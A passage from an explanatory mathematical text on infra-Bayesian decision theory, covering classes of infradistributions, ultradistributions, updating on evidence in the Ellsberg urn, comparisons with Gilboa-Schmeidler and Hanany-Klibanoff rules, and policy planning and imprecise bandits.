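| Sharp | All distributions on a compact set C of outcomes, with b = 0 | h(f) = min f over C | A list of possible outcomes and no other information |
| Ordinary distribution | A single point with λ = 1 and b = 0 | h is linear | One probability distribution |

Here is an example of each on the outcomes heads and tails, for a bet that pays x on heads and y on tails.

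| Class | Corners of the set of minimal points | h |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | (δ_heads, 0) and (2δ_tails, 0) | min(x, 2y) |
| Cohomogeneous | (δ_heads, 0) and (½δ_tails, ½) | min(x, ½y + ½) |
| C-additive | (δ_heads, 0) and (δ_tails, ½) | min(x, y + ½) |
| Crisp | (¾δ_heads + ¼δ_tails, 0) and (¼δ_heads + ¾δ_tails, 0) | min(¾x + ¼y, ¼x + ¾y) |
| Sharp | (δ_heads, 0) and (δ_tails, 0) | min(x, y) |
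| Ordinary distribution | (½δ_heads + ½δ_tails, 0) | ½x + ½y |

The top three rows differ only on tails, where the payoff is doubled under the homogeneous belief, replaced by 1 half the time under the cohomogeneous one, and increased by ½ under the C-additive one. Some infradistributions belong to none of these classes. For example, min(2E_μ(f), 1) has minimal points (2μ, 0) and (0, 1), which differ in λ, b and λ + b.

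Checking the corners is enough, because if two a-measures satisfy the same condition (b = 0, λ = 1 or λ + b = 1), so does every mixture of them. For the same reason, a classical or Knightian mixture of two crisp beliefs is crisp, and the same holds for homogeneous, cohomogeneous and C-additive beliefs. A classical mixture of two sharp beliefs, however, may not be sharp. Certainty of heads and certainty of tails are both sharp, but their equal-weight classical mixture is a fair coin, which is not.

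Kosoy treats the homogeneous, cohomogeneous and C-additive classes as literal fuzzy sets of distributions. Each class's condition links the scale λ and the offset b, so for payoffs between 0 and 1 a single number gives each distribution μ's degree of membership. That number is λ in the homogeneous and cohomogeneous classes and b in the C-additive class.

### Why any two conditions imply the third

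An infradistribution that satisfies any two of the homogeneous, cohomogeneous and C-additive conditions is crisp, and therefore satisfies all three. This follows from the value an a-measure assigns to a guaranteed payoff c. That value is λc + b, a straight line in c with slope λ, height b at c = 0 and height λ + b at c = 1.

- In a homogeneous infradistribution, the line for every minimal point passes through height 0 at c = 0.
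- In a cohomogeneous one, every line passes through height 1 at c = 1.
- In a C-additive one, every line has slope 1.

Two points determine a line, as do one point and a slope, so any two of the conditions leave only the line through the origin with slope 1. That line has λ = 1 and b = 0.

If the infradistribution is homogeneous, meaning that every minimal point has b = 0, then the weaker condition that every minimal point has λ ≤ 1 can replace C-additivity. Normalisation requires λ + b to be at least 1, so λ must be exactly 1, and the belief is again crisp.

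The same picture explains why the identities for h match the conditions on minimal points. The minimal points are the flat surfaces that touch the graph of h from above, as *LBIT Proofs 1* notes. If b = 0 throughout, every surface passes through the origin, and multiplying f by a multiplies every value by a. Conversely, suppose that h satisfies h(af) = a·h(f), and take any minimal point (m, b). Its value for af is never below h(af), so

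a·m(f) + b ≥ a·h(f) for every a > 0.

Dividing by a gives m(f) + b/a ≥ h(f). As a grows, b/a goes to 0, so m(f) ≥ h(f) for every f. The pair (m, 0) therefore also belongs to the set, and (m, b) can be minimal only if b = 0. The cohomogeneous identity follows from the same argument with payoffs measured from 1 instead of 0, so that λ + b − 1 replaces b.

The C-additive identity requires each minimal point to satisfy λc + b ≥ c for every c. This fails for large positive c if λ < 1 and for large negative c if λ > 1, so λ = 1. It follows that h(c + f) = c + h(f) also holds for every payoff function f.

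An ordinary distribution is the case where h is linear, meaning that h(cf + dg) = c·h(f) + d·h(g) for all numbers c and d, including negative ones. A linear h is homogeneous, and it is C-additive because h(c) = c·h(1) = c, so it is crisp. It also satisfies h(−f) = −h(f), so the lowest and highest expected payoffs of every bet are equal. For a bet on a single outcome, this means every distribution in the credal set gives that outcome the same probability, so on a finite sample space the set contains only one distribution.

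If a belief is already known to be crisp, a quicker test is to add up the lower probabilities of the individual outcomes. They sum to 1 if the belief is an ordinary distribution and to less than 1 otherwise.

### The urn and the coin

The minimal points of the 90-ball urn are the distributions with P(red) = 1/3, each with scale 1 and offset 0, so the urn is crisp. The functional gives the same result. Replacing f by c + af in the urn's formula gives

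(c + a·f(red))/3 + (2/3)(c + a·min(f(black), f(yellow))) = c + a·h(f).

A credal set is enough to describe the urn before the bettor draws a ball. An ordinary distribution can't describe it, because the lower probabilities of red, black and yellow are 1/3, 0 and 0, which sum to less than 1. A sharp belief can't either, because it values any bet that pays 1 on an event and 0 otherwise at either 0 or 1, and the bet on red is worth 1/3.

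For the coin whose organiser may call the bet off, every minimal point on the segment has λ + b = 1, but only the point for certainty of heads has λ = 1 and b = 0. The belief is therefore cohomogeneous but not crisp, which is why no credal set on heads and tails could match its values.

### How the result depends on the payoffs allowed

On certain payoffs, the coin belief can look C-additive. Its functional gives

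h(c) = min(c, ½c + ½).

This equals c for every c between 0 and 1, but at c = 2 it is 1.5, so the identity fails. The failure does not appear if all payoffs must lie between 0 and 1.

Passing the check on that range shows only that at least one minimal point is an ordinary distribution, which here is certainty of heads. It does not determine the scale of the other minimal points. At each minimal point, a guaranteed payoff c has the value λc + b = (1 − c)b + c(λ + b). Normalisation makes b at least 0 and λ + b at least 1, so for c strictly between 0 and 1, this value equals c only if b = 0 and λ + b = 1.

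When payoffs are restricted, the test is whether h(c + f) = c + h(f) whenever f and c + f both stay within the range. The coin belief fails this test because adding 0.2 to both payoffs of the earlier bet raised its value by only 0.1.

Other beliefs pass every check when payoffs are restricted to between 0 and 1. For example, the a-measure (½δ_heads, ½) is redundant beside (δ_heads, 0) on that range, so a belief built from the two is simply certainty of heads. If payoffs can exceed 1, the same belief is cohomogeneous and has two distinct corners. Both classifications are correct because each describes how the agent values the bets it can face.

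A failure of h(c) = c also affects bets that don't pay a constant. Suppose an agent forms a joint belief about an ordinary fair coin and the coin with the two arrangements. To value a bet, it finds the second coin's worst-case value for each result of the first, then averages the two values. A bet that pays 3 if the fair coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, should be worth 1.5 whatever the second coin does. But the second belief values a certain 3 at 2 and a certain 0 at 0, so the joint belief values the bet at 1. If the second belief were C-additive, including it would not change the value of bets on the first coin. Including the current second belief would not change the bet's value either if the bet paid 0.3 instead of 3.

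### Taking the highest value

An ultradistribution is the optimistic counterpart of an infradistribution. It assigns each payoff function the highest value over a set of pairs (m, b) with b ≤ 0, so its functional is convex instead of concave. Lowering an offset b can never raise the highest value, so the set includes every pair obtained by lowering a member's offset, and maximal points play the role that minimal points play for infradistributions.

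The mirror image of a crisp belief h is the upper expectation, −h(−f). In the urn, a bet on black is then worth 2/3 and a bet on red 1/3, so an agent that maximised these values would seek out the ambiguity that most people avoid. If h is not crisp, −h(−f) may not be normalised. For example, min(x, 2y) becomes max(x, 2y), which assigns a value of 2 to a guaranteed payoff of 1.

An agent that uses an ultradistribution to evaluate losses minimises its highest expected loss. This is the worst case, so the agent is as cautious as one that maximises its lowest expected payoff. Kosoy and Appel use ultradistributions with losses in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a theory of agents that treat themselves as part of the physical universe, and call the choice purely notational. Appel had first written most of the proofs with infradistributions, and converting them was fairly easy.

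### Measures with total mass at most 1

The sets in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* consist of contributions. On a finite sample space, a contribution θ gives each outcome a weight of at least 0, and the weights add up to at most 1. A homogeneous ultracontribution is a nonempty, closed and convex set Θ of contributions that is also downward closed, meaning that if it contains θ, it contains every contribution whose weights are no larger than θ's. It values a loss function ℓ at

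Θ(ℓ) = max θ(ℓ), over all θ in Θ,

where θ(ℓ) is the sum of θ(x)ℓ(x) over the outcomes. If at least one member has a total mass of exactly 1, the set is a homogeneous ultradistribution, and a certain loss of 1 has value 1.

These sets are the cohomogeneous class in another notation. Let the loss be the amount by which a payoff falls short of 1, so ℓ = 1 − f. If λ + b = 1, then

1 − (m(f) + b) = λ − m(f) = m(1 − f) = m(ℓ).

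The missing mass 1 − λ now represents the offset, as the probability that the agent loses nothing. Converting the coin belief means dropping the offsets from δ_heads and ½δ_tails, taking mixtures, and adding all smaller measures. A bet that pays 0.8 on heads and 0.2 on tails has losses of 0.2 and 0.8. The highest expected loss is max(0.2, ½ × 0.8) = 0.4, so the payoff value is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, as before.

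Converting a credal set takes only the last of these steps. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* gives an example with two states, A and B, in which the next state after A is B with a probability between 2/3 and 1. The downward closure consists of all pairs of nonnegative weights, u on A and v on B, with u ≤ 1/3 and u + v ≤ 1. If the loss is 3 at A and 1 at B, the highest expected loss is 3 × 1/3 + 2/3 = 5/3 on both the credal set and its downward closure. The conversion loses no information, because the members of the closure with total mass 1 are exactly the original distributions.

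The two sets give different values when losses can be negative. A guaranteed loss of −1 has value −1 on the credal set but 0 on the downward closure, which contains the measure that gives every outcome zero weight. The match therefore holds for losses of at least 0, or equivalently for payoffs of at most 1.

Not every homogeneous ultradistribution comes from a credal set. The coin belief doesn't, because its only member with total mass 1 is δ_heads, whose downward closure leaves out ½δ_tails. This is consistent with the earlier result that a homogeneous infradistribution with scales of at most 1 is crisp, because the two definitions optimise in opposite directions. When the agent takes the lowest payoff, including a measure with mass ½ and no offset would mean valuing a guaranteed payoff of 1 at ½, which normalisation forbids. When the agent takes the highest loss, normalisation allows the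 same measure as long as some other member has mass 1.

*Infra-Bayesian Logic* extends the definitions to compact Polish spaces and treats the sets as logical statements. "And" is the intersection of two sets, and "or" is the convex hull of their union. Certainty of heads and certainty of tails have no distribution in common, so as credal sets their intersection is empty and does not define a belief. The intersection of their downward closures contains only the zero measure. This set represents falsehood, under which every loss has value 0.

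This logic breaks some familiar rules, including the distributive law. One example is the statement "the coin is fair, and it is certain to land heads or certain to land tails". The "or" contains every mixture of the two certainties, including the fair coin, so the whole statement reduces to "the coin is fair", and a certain loss of 1 has value 1. In ordinary logic, the original statement would be equivalent to "fair and certain heads, or fair and certain tails". Here, each half of that second statement allows a weight of at most ½ on one outcome and none on the other. No mixture of the halves has a total mass above ½, so the certain loss has value ½.

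The symbol □X has different meanings in different posts. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, it stands for the homogeneous ultradistributions on X, while in *Infra-Bayesian Logic* it stands for all the homogeneous ultracontributions.

### Common mistakes

People can easily confuse a set of outcomes with a set of distributions. "The ball is red, black or yellow" lists outcomes, and the matching sharp belief allows every distribution on them. An agent that used this belief for the urn would value a bet on red at 0, because the belief omits the fact that a third of the balls are red. The opposite mistake is to apply convexity to outcomes. If a die is certain to land on 1 or 6, the sharp belief contains every mixture of those two certainties, but no distribution that gives probability to the faces in between. Adding those faces would lower the value of a bet on "1 or 6" from 1 to 0.

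Testing h on too few payoff functions can make a belief look simpler than it is. The homogeneous belief min(x, 2y) satisfies h(c) = c for every c ≥ 0 but not for negative c, since h(−1) = −2. The belief min(x, ½y + 1) satisfies h(c) = c at c = 2 but not at c = 3. Tests of scaling can mislead too. Under the C-additive belief min(x, y + ½), a bet that pays 0.2 on heads and 0.1 on tails is worth 0.2, and five times the bet is worth 1, as scaling requires. But ten times the bet is worth 1.5 instead of 2. Because h is concave and h(0) = 0, the ratio h(af)/a never rises as a grows, so large multiples are the most useful to test. One failure disproves an identity, but proving that it holds takes algebra or a complete list of minimal points.

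A scale above 1 cannot be read as a probability. For (2δ_tails, 0), the chance of calling the bet off would be −1. Such a scale makes sense only in terms of guarantees. Under min(x, 2y), a bet that pays 0.6 on heads and 0.3 on tails has value 0.6. If the coin always lands tails, the agent is guaranteed only half that value, 0.3, because the scale is 2.

Skipping step 2 of the test causes the opposite error, making a crisp belief look as if it needs offsets. Suppose someone lists (δ_heads, 0), (δ_tails, 0) and (½δ_heads + ½δ_tails, 0.2). The third entry is never the worst case for any bet, because an equal mixture of the first two has the same measure and an offset of 0. Without the third entry, the list describes the sharp belief min(x, y), which a credal set can represent.

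## Updating on evidence under each definition

Someone draws a ball from the 90-ball urn, in which 30 balls are red and the probability t of black lies between 0 and 2/3. They tell the bettor that the ball isn't yellow. The standard update for credal sets and lower expectations can reverse a choice that the bettor planned in advance. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this, but computing it requires knowing what the bettor would have received if the ball had been yellow.

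### Conditioning every distribution

The standard way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each of its distributions, leaving out any that give the evidence probability zero. In the urn, "not yellow" has probability 1/3 + t, so

P(red | not yellow) = (1/3)/(1/3 + t).

This is 1 when t = 0 and 1/3 when t = 2/3. The updated credal set therefore contains every distribution on red and black that gives red a probability of at least 1/3. Its lower expectation is

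min(f(red), f(red)/3 + 2f(black)/3).

The lower expectation can also be updated directly, without going through the distributions. Let E be the event that the agent has learned. The updated value of f is the number c for which a bet that pays f if E happens, and c if it doesn't, was worth exactly c beforehand. For the urn, c solves

f(red)/3 + (2/3)·min(f(black), c) = c.

The solution is 1/3 for a bet that pays 1 on red and 0 for a bet that pays 1 on black. The method works because the combined bet has expected value P(E)·E_P(f | E) + (1 − P(E))·c under a distribution P. If P(E) is positive, this is at least c exactly when the conditional expectation is at least c.

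In *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Pires (2002) turned this equation into an axiom about preferences. She showed that if every distribution in the set gives E a positive probability, an agent who satisfies this axiom and the usual ones must condition every distribution on E. The agent therefore keeps even distributions that made E very unlikely. Pires thinks this suits a cautious agent, who wouldn't reject a distribution without being sure it was wrong.

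### How the bettor's preference reverses

Suppose the bettor can choose red or black after hearing whether the ball is yellow. The bet pays 1 if the ball has the chosen colour and a fixed amount if the ball is yellow, whichever colour the bettor would have chosen.

| Payoff on yellow | Red, beforehand | Black, beforehand | Red, after "not yellow" | Black, after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
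| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

When yellow pays 1, the bettor plans to choose black if they hear "not yellow", but chooses red once they hear it. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency.

The reversal can be expensive. A bettor who holds a ticket on "black or yellow" and learns that the ball isn't yellow would pay up to 1/3 to exchange it for a ticket on red. If the exchange costs 0.2, the plan pays 0.8 on red, −0.2 on black and 1 on yellow. Before the evidence arrives, the plan's worst-case expected value is 2/15, compared with 2/3 for keeping the ticket. Even if the exchange is free, the plan is worth only 1/3, so a bettor who foresees the switch would pay up to 1/3 not to hear the evidence.

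*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) shows that the problem doesn't require such extreme ignorance. In the colours used here, its example restricts t to between 1/4 and 5/12. Beforehand, "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" is worth 7/12. After learning "not yellow", red is worth 4/9 and black is worth 3/7, so the preference still reverses.

No other updating rule can preserve the usual Ellsberg preferences if it ignores the payoff on yellow. Those preferences favour red in one row of the table and black in the other. Once the bettor knows that the ball isn't yellow, both rows offer the same choice between red and black, so a rule that ignores the yellow payoff must choose the same colour in both.

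Rectangular credal sets avoid reversals. A set is rectangular for an event if combining any member's probability for the event with any members' conditional probabilities given the event and given its complement always produces a member of the set. The urn's set is not rectangular for the event "not yellow". One member gives "not yellow" probability 1, and another gives red probability 1 conditional on "not yellow". Combining them would give red probability 1, but only a third of the balls are red.

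Adding all the missing combinations to the urn's set would allow red to have any probability from 1/9 to 1. "Red or yellow" would then be worth 1/3 and "black or yellow" 0, so the bettor would choose red before and after seeing the evidence. These choices are consistent, but only because the bettor has discarded the one thing they knew about the urn, that red has probability 1/3.

### Dilation and inertia

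Conditioning every distribution can also make a belief less precise. The probability of red was exactly 1/3 before the evidence and ranged from 1/3 to 1 afterwards. This widening is called dilation, and it is most puzzling when it happens whatever the agent learns.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example by Roger White in which an observer has no idea whether some proposition X is true. Someone who knows writes whichever is true, "X" or "not X", on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. They hide which side is heads and toss the coin, which lands with "X" facing up. If X has probability x, the probability that the coin lands heads with "X" facing up is x/2. The probability that "X" faces up is 1/2, so the updated probability of heads is x, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If "not X" had landed face up, the updated probability would have been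 1 − x, which has the same range.

White objects that an observer who knows their probability of heads is about to become this imprecise should already regard it as imprecise. One reply is that the two updated sets differ, even though they give heads the same range. Each distribution's probability of heads moves from 1/2 to x in one case and to 1 − x in the other, and these average to 1/2. This explains the widening but doesn't help an agent that follows the worst-case rule. That agent would pay 0.40 for a bet on heads before looking at the coin and nothing after looking, whichever side is up.

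With some beliefs, evidence doesn't change the range of probabilities, which is called belief inertia. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the agent allows every probability from 0 to 1 that it is the 90% coin. After five heads in a row, the range is still 0 to 1. Walley replied that such a prior is a trivial model of complete ignorance, and that an agent with a prior close to it can still learn. If the range starts at 0.01 to 0.99, five heads multiply the odds of the 90% coin by 9⁵ = 59,049, and the lowest probability rises to 0.998.

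### The infra-Bayesian update

The infra-Bayesian update takes an extra input g, the off-event payoff, which is the payoff assumed on outcomes that the evidence has ruled out. Write f★g for the payoff function that equals f on the event E and g elsewhere. The update has four steps:

1. Extend f to the whole sample space as f★g.
2. Find its value under the original belief, h(f★g).
3. Subtract h(0★g), the value when f is 0 throughout E.
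4. Divide by the gap h(1★g) − h(0★g), which is how much the value rises when f goes from 0 to 1 throughout E.

The updated value of f is therefore

(h(f★g) − h(0★g)) / (h(1★g) − h(0★g)).

The last two steps are the usual normalisation, so the update fails if the gap is zero.

In the urn, g is a single number, the payoff on yellow. Step 2 gives f(red)/3 + (2/3)·min(f(black), g). For payoffs between 0 and 1, the value at f = 0 is 0, so step 3 changes nothing here. The last two columns show the updated values of bets that pay 1 on one colour.

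| g | Gap | Updated value of f | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | f(red) | 1 | 0 |
| ½ | 2/3 | ½f(red) + min(f(black), ½) | ½ | ½ |
| 1 | 1 | f(red)/3 + 2f(black)/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

With g = 1, black is worth more than red, as it was before the update when yellow paid 1. With g = 0, red is worth more, as it was when yellow paid nothing. With g = ½, the two tie, as they did before the update at 1/3 each.

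Evidence can also make outcomes less likely without ruling them out. Let L(x) be the probability of the agent's observation given outcome x. Step 1 then uses L·f + (1 − L)·g instead of f★g, and the other steps stay the same. This version is useful on infinite sample spaces, where infradistributions assign values only to continuous payoffs and switching abruptly from f to g may create a discontinuity. Abrupt switching doesn't create one for an event such as "the first ten observations were these", because with discrete observations that event is both open and closed.

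### Turning ruled-out mass into offset

The same update can be applied to each a-measure (m, b) in the infradistribution:

1. Remove the part of m that lies outside E.
2. Add to b what the removed part would have earned, which is the integral of g over it.
3. Subtract h(0★g) from the offset.
4. Divide the measure and the offset by the gap.

Taking the closure and upper completion of the resulting set, where needed, gives the updated infradistribution. For the urn with g = ½, updating a distribution with P(black) = t removes the yellow mass of 2/3 − t and adds half that amount as an offset. Dividing by the gap of 2/3 gives the following a-measures.

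| t | Updated measure | Updated offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ½δ_red | ½ |
| 1/3 | ½δ_red + ½δ_black | ¼ |
| 2/3 | ½δ_red + δ_black | 0 |

The minimal points form a segment from (½δ_red + δ_black, 0) to (½δ_red, ½). The scale λ ranges from ½ to 3/2 and λ + b ranges from 1 to 3/2, so the updated belief isn't homogeneous, cohomogeneous or C-additive. Before this one update, the belief about the urn was a credal set, which has all three properties.

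No credal set could even rank options the way the updated belief does. Let option A pay 1 on black and nothing on red, and let option B pay 0.6 on red and 0.3 on black. Under the updated belief, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.6. If the payoffs on red and black all halve, A is still worth 0.5 but B is worth only 0.3, so the order reverses. With a credal set, both values would halve and the order would stay the same. The order changes under the updated belief because an option's value depends on whether its payoff on black is above or below the ½ assumed on yellow, which stays fixed when the other payoffs halve.

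### Why the update keeps earlier preferences

Let g be the payoff that the agent would really have received if E hadn't happened. Any two options that differ only on E can be written as f₁★g and f₂★g. The updated value of each fᵢ is

(h(fᵢ★g) − h(0★g)) / D, where D = h(1★g) − h(0★g).

Neither D nor h(0★g) depends on which option the agent chooses. So if D is positive, f₁ has a higher updated value than f₂ exactly when f₁★g had a higher value than f₂★g before the update. Updating therefore doesn't change which plan is best among those that give the same utility outside the event.

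If h is a single probability distribution p, then h(f★g) is the sum of p(x)f(x) over E plus the sum of p(x)g(x) outside it. Step 3 removes the second sum, whatever g is. The gap is p(E), so the result is the ordinary conditional expectation. An agent with a single distribution can therefore ignore g. With a set of distributions, g can affect which distribution gives the worst case, and subtracting a constant doesn't undo this.

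Updating on one event and then on another, using the same g both times, gives the same result as updating on both events at once.

### Assuming the worst or best payoff off the event

Updating with g = 0 keeps a homogeneous belief homogeneous, because the mass outside the event adds nothing to the offsets that were 0. A cohomogeneous belief stays cohomogeneous when g = 1. Each unit of mass removed from the measure adds one unit to the offset, so λ + b is still 1. Steps 3 and 4 then subtract h(0★1) from this sum and divide the result by 1 − h(0★1), which brings it back to 1.

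A credal set is both homogeneous and cohomogeneous, so each of these updates preserves at least one of the two properties. But the result may not be a credal set if payoffs can lie outside the range from 0 to 1. For the urn, updating with g = 0 gives f(red) + 2·min(f(black), 0), which is homogeneous but not crisp. Updating with g = 1 gives f(red)/3 + (2/3)·min(f(black), 1), which is cohomogeneous but not crisp.

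An agent that doesn't care what happens off the event might seem to need g = 0. But Kosoy and Appel argue that g = 1 represents this attitude better, and the coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time supports them. Suppose the agent has no probabilities for the two biases and sees five heads in a row. Let v₁ be the expected payoff of a bet on the next toss if the coin favours heads, and v₂ its expected payoff if the coin favours tails. The updated values are

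- min(59,049·v₁, v₂) with g = 0
- min(v₁, 1 − (1 − v₂)/59,049) with g = 1.

A bet that pays 1 on another head is worth 0.1 with g = 0 and 0.9 with g = 1. With g = 0, the worst case is the bias that made the evidence least likely, because the agent is most likely to receive nothing under that bias. With g = 1, the bias towards tails can lower the value of a bet by at most 1/59,049, so the update avoids the inertia that results from conditioning every distribution.

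### Updating several hypotheses at once

Suppose an agent gives prior probabilities w₁, w₂, … to infradistributions h₁, h₂, …, and let Dᵢ be the gap for hᵢ. Updating the mixture is the same as updating each hᵢ separately and then mixing the results with weights proportional to wᵢDᵢ. This holds because step 3, applied to the mixture, gives the sum of wᵢ(hᵢ(f★g) − hᵢ(0★g)), and each term is wᵢDᵢ times the updated value of f under hᵢ. The gap for the mixture is the sum of the wᵢDᵢ, so dividing by it gives the weighted average of the updated values.

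For ordinary distributions, Dᵢ is the probability of the evidence under hypothesis i, and the theorem reduces to Bayes' rule. For other infradistributions, Dᵢ measures how much the expected value under hypothesis i depends on the payoff if the event occurs. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the urn has the usual unknown composition or that it holds 30 balls of each colour. After the agent learns that the drawn ball is not yellow, the weights on these two hypotheses depend on g.

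| g | Gap, unknown composition | Gap, 30 of each | Updated weight on unknown composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| ½ | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/5 |

A hypothesis with a gap of zero drops out, because under that hypothesis nothing the agent does after seeing the evidence can improve the worst case. The update is still defined as long as at least one hypothesis has a positive gap.

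### Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed the basic idea before infra-Bayesianism, in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), and Pires describes their rule. To compare two options after an event, the agent gives both the same payoff if the event doesn't happen, and keeps the preference it had beforehand between the resulting options. Gilboa and Schmeidler argued for using the best possible prize as this payoff. The agent is then disappointed that the event happened, which they thought suited a pessimist.

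For a class of beliefs that includes the urn, using the best prize is equivalent to maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence its highest probability and conditions them on that evidence. "Not yellow" is most likely when t = 2/3, which gives red a probability of 1/3 and black 2/3, the same result as g = 1. The two methods can differ for other beliefs. For the coin with five heads, maximum-likelihood updating would discard the bias towards tails completely.

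Always using the best prize as the fixed payoff also causes a reversal, but in the other row of the table. If yellow pays nothing, the bettor prefers red beforehand and black afterwards. To avoid reversals, the fixed payoff must be what the agent's own plan would pay if the event did not occur. Hanany and Klibanoff attribute a rule of this form to Mark Machina and David Schmeidler, and point out that it cannot work in general if the updated preferences must also come from a credal set. The urn with g = ½ is an example.

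Hanany and Klibanoff's solution is to keep credal sets but condition only some of the distributions in them, chosen to suit the decision at hand. Their version of the urn adds a third option that pays 19/36 whether the ball is red or black. To be consistent, the updated probability of red must then be at least 19/36 if yellow pays 0, and at most 17/36 if yellow pays 1. They prove that every consistent rule of this kind must depend on which options are available.

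The infra-Bayesian update needs only g, not the list of options. For the same urn, it gives red a probability of 4/7 when g = 0 and 4/9 when g = 1, and the third option ranks second in both cases, as it did before the update. The tradeoff is that the updated beliefs are not credal sets.

Infra-Bayesianism mainly adds a way to represent the result of updating. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule produces a new preference ordering, whereas the infra-Bayesian version produces an infradistribution, which the agent can mix with others or update again. Infra-Bayesianism's developers acknowledge that the two rules are equivalent, and regard combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory as their main contribution.

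### Does the update still describe a belief?

A natural objection is that this update depends on the payoffs as well as the evidence, even though the payoff on a ticket gives no information about the colour of a ball. Two bettors can start with the same belief about the urn and hear the same evidence, yet one becomes certain of red and the other gives red a probability of 1/3, only because their tickets pay different amounts on yellow. The weights in the mixture table also change with the stakes.

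The objection is right about the word "belief". If someone asks how likely red is after "not yellow", "between 1/3 and 1" is a better answer than any of the three updated values. But that range doesn't tell the bettor how to carry out an earlier plan. Hanany and Klibanoff note that several authors have proved versions of the same conflict. Under standard assumptions, an agent must have ordinary expected-utility preferences if it satisfies all of these conditions:

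- Its plans are dynamically consistent.
- Its choices after an event ignore what would have happened otherwise.
- It cares only about which payoff each outcome leads to, and not about the order in which it learns things.

An agent that follows the worst-case rule with a set like the urn's therefore has to give up at least one of them. The infra-Bayesian agent gives up the second. It can be described as choosing a policy in advance, a full plan for every possible observation, and evaluating that policy with its original belief. The update then works out what the policy requires after a particular observation, so it depends on payoffs just as a plan does. One practical difficulty is that g depends on what the agent would have done in situations that didn't arise, so the agent needs to know the rest of its plan to update correctly.

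Planning in advance can matter even without Knightian uncertainty, if the agent's policy affects which situations it ends up in. In a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, a driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert and offers a lift only if he predicts that the hitchhiker will pay him in the city. Suppose the driver's predictions are right 99% of the time, and dying is worth 0, surviving and paying 0.4, and surviving without paying 0.5. If we update on survival with g = 0 and leave out the common rescaling, the policy of paying has a scale of 0.99 and a value of 0.396, while refusing to pay has a scale of 0.01 and a value of 0.005. A hitchhiker who conditions on survival separately for each policy would compare 0.4 with 0.5 and refuse to pay, so the driver would usually leave him to die.

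In the philosopher Edward McClennen's resolute choice, the agent also follows its original plan, but without changing its updated preferences. The bettor can condition every distribution, report a probability range of 1/3 to 1 for red, and still choose black because that was the plan. This separates belief from action more clearly than the infra-Bayesian update does, though McClennen doesn't explain how the agent manages to act against its current preferences.

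Others accept the inconsistency. A sophisticated agent, in the economists' sense, predicts its own later choices and treats them as fixed when it plans. It expects its own reversal, but it may still pay to avoid information, as the bettor with the ticket on "black or yellow" would. Another option is to give up the third condition. *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2018) proposes a rule under which the updated value of a bet depends only on its payoffs within the event, and agents plan by working backwards from later choices. These agents may care about when they learn something as well as what they learn.

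## Choosing a definition for a decision or learning problem

The theorems about learning use credal sets, the first program to run infra-Bayesian agents uses a-measures, and infra-Bayesian physicalism uses sets of measures with a total mass of at most 1. The choice of definition depends largely on whether an agent can settle its whole plan beforehand or has to update its belief partway through.

### Planning a whole policy with credal sets

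An agent that acts repeatedly affects what it later observes, unlike someone betting on the colours in an urn, so its hypotheses need a credal set for each policy. A policy specifies an action after every history of actions and observations, and an environment specifies the probability of each observation after every history. Together they determine one probability distribution over complete histories. A crisp causal law is defined by a set of environments, and it maps each policy to the closed convex hull of the distributions that the policy produces in them.

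Suppose a policy starts with an action after which a light flashes with probability 1/12 in one environment and probability 1 in another. The law maps this policy to all distributions in which the probability of a flash is between 1/12 and 1. If the loss is 1 when the light stays dark and 0 when it flashes, the policy's highest expected loss is 11/12. The agent calculates the highest expected loss for every policy and chooses the policy for which it is lowest.

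The agent judges every policy by its original belief and never updates, so the urn bettor's reversal can't happen and a credal set is enough. The difficulty is the number of policies. With two possible observations per round, ten rounds contain 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 situations where the agent must act. With two actions available in each, there are 2¹⁰²³ policies. Updating lets an agent work on one situation at a time, and a-measures can help with this.

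Policies in this theory are deterministic. To randomise, the agent chooses to run a random number generator as its action, and the result becomes part of the next observation. A law can then allow for a generator that is biased or that the environment can influence.

An agent's regret under a law is its worst-case expected loss minus the lowest worst-case expected loss that any policy achieves. A class of laws is learnable if some family of policies has regret that approaches zero under every law in the class as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. If a countable class is learnable, an agent will learn it by giving every law a nonzero prior probability and minimising its average worst-case expected loss under that prior.

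An agent that can't put probabilities on environments can still reasonably put them on laws, because a simple law, such as "every other bit is 0", can hold in a world that the agent could never model completely. The agent could start from an idealised prior that favours simple hypotheses, then replace each hypothesis with a vaguer law that it can compute with. Complicated laws get less weight, so learning them slowly matters less.

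### Bandits with an unknown credal set for each arm

A multi-armed bandit is a learning problem in which the agent repeatedly picks an option, called an arm, and sees an outcome. In Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, each arm x has a credal set H(x) over outcomes. The agent knows the reward r(x, y) for each arm and outcome, and it knows a class of hypotheses that contains H, but not which hypothesis is H. Each round has four steps:

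1. The agent picks an arm x.
2. Murphy picks any distribution in H(x), and may base the choice on the arm and on everything that has happened so far.
3. Chance draws an outcome y from that distribution.
4. The agent sees y and receives r(x, y).

The worst-case value of an arm is v(x) = min E_P(r(x, y)), with the minimum over all P in H(x). The regret over N rounds is

N · max v(x) − the lowest expected total reward that Murphy can force on the agent,

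with the maximum over all arms. Suppose arm A pays ½ on average, while arm B's average can be anything from 0.3 to 0.9 in each round. The best worst-case value is ½, so an agent that always plays A has no regret, even if B would have paid 0.9 every time.

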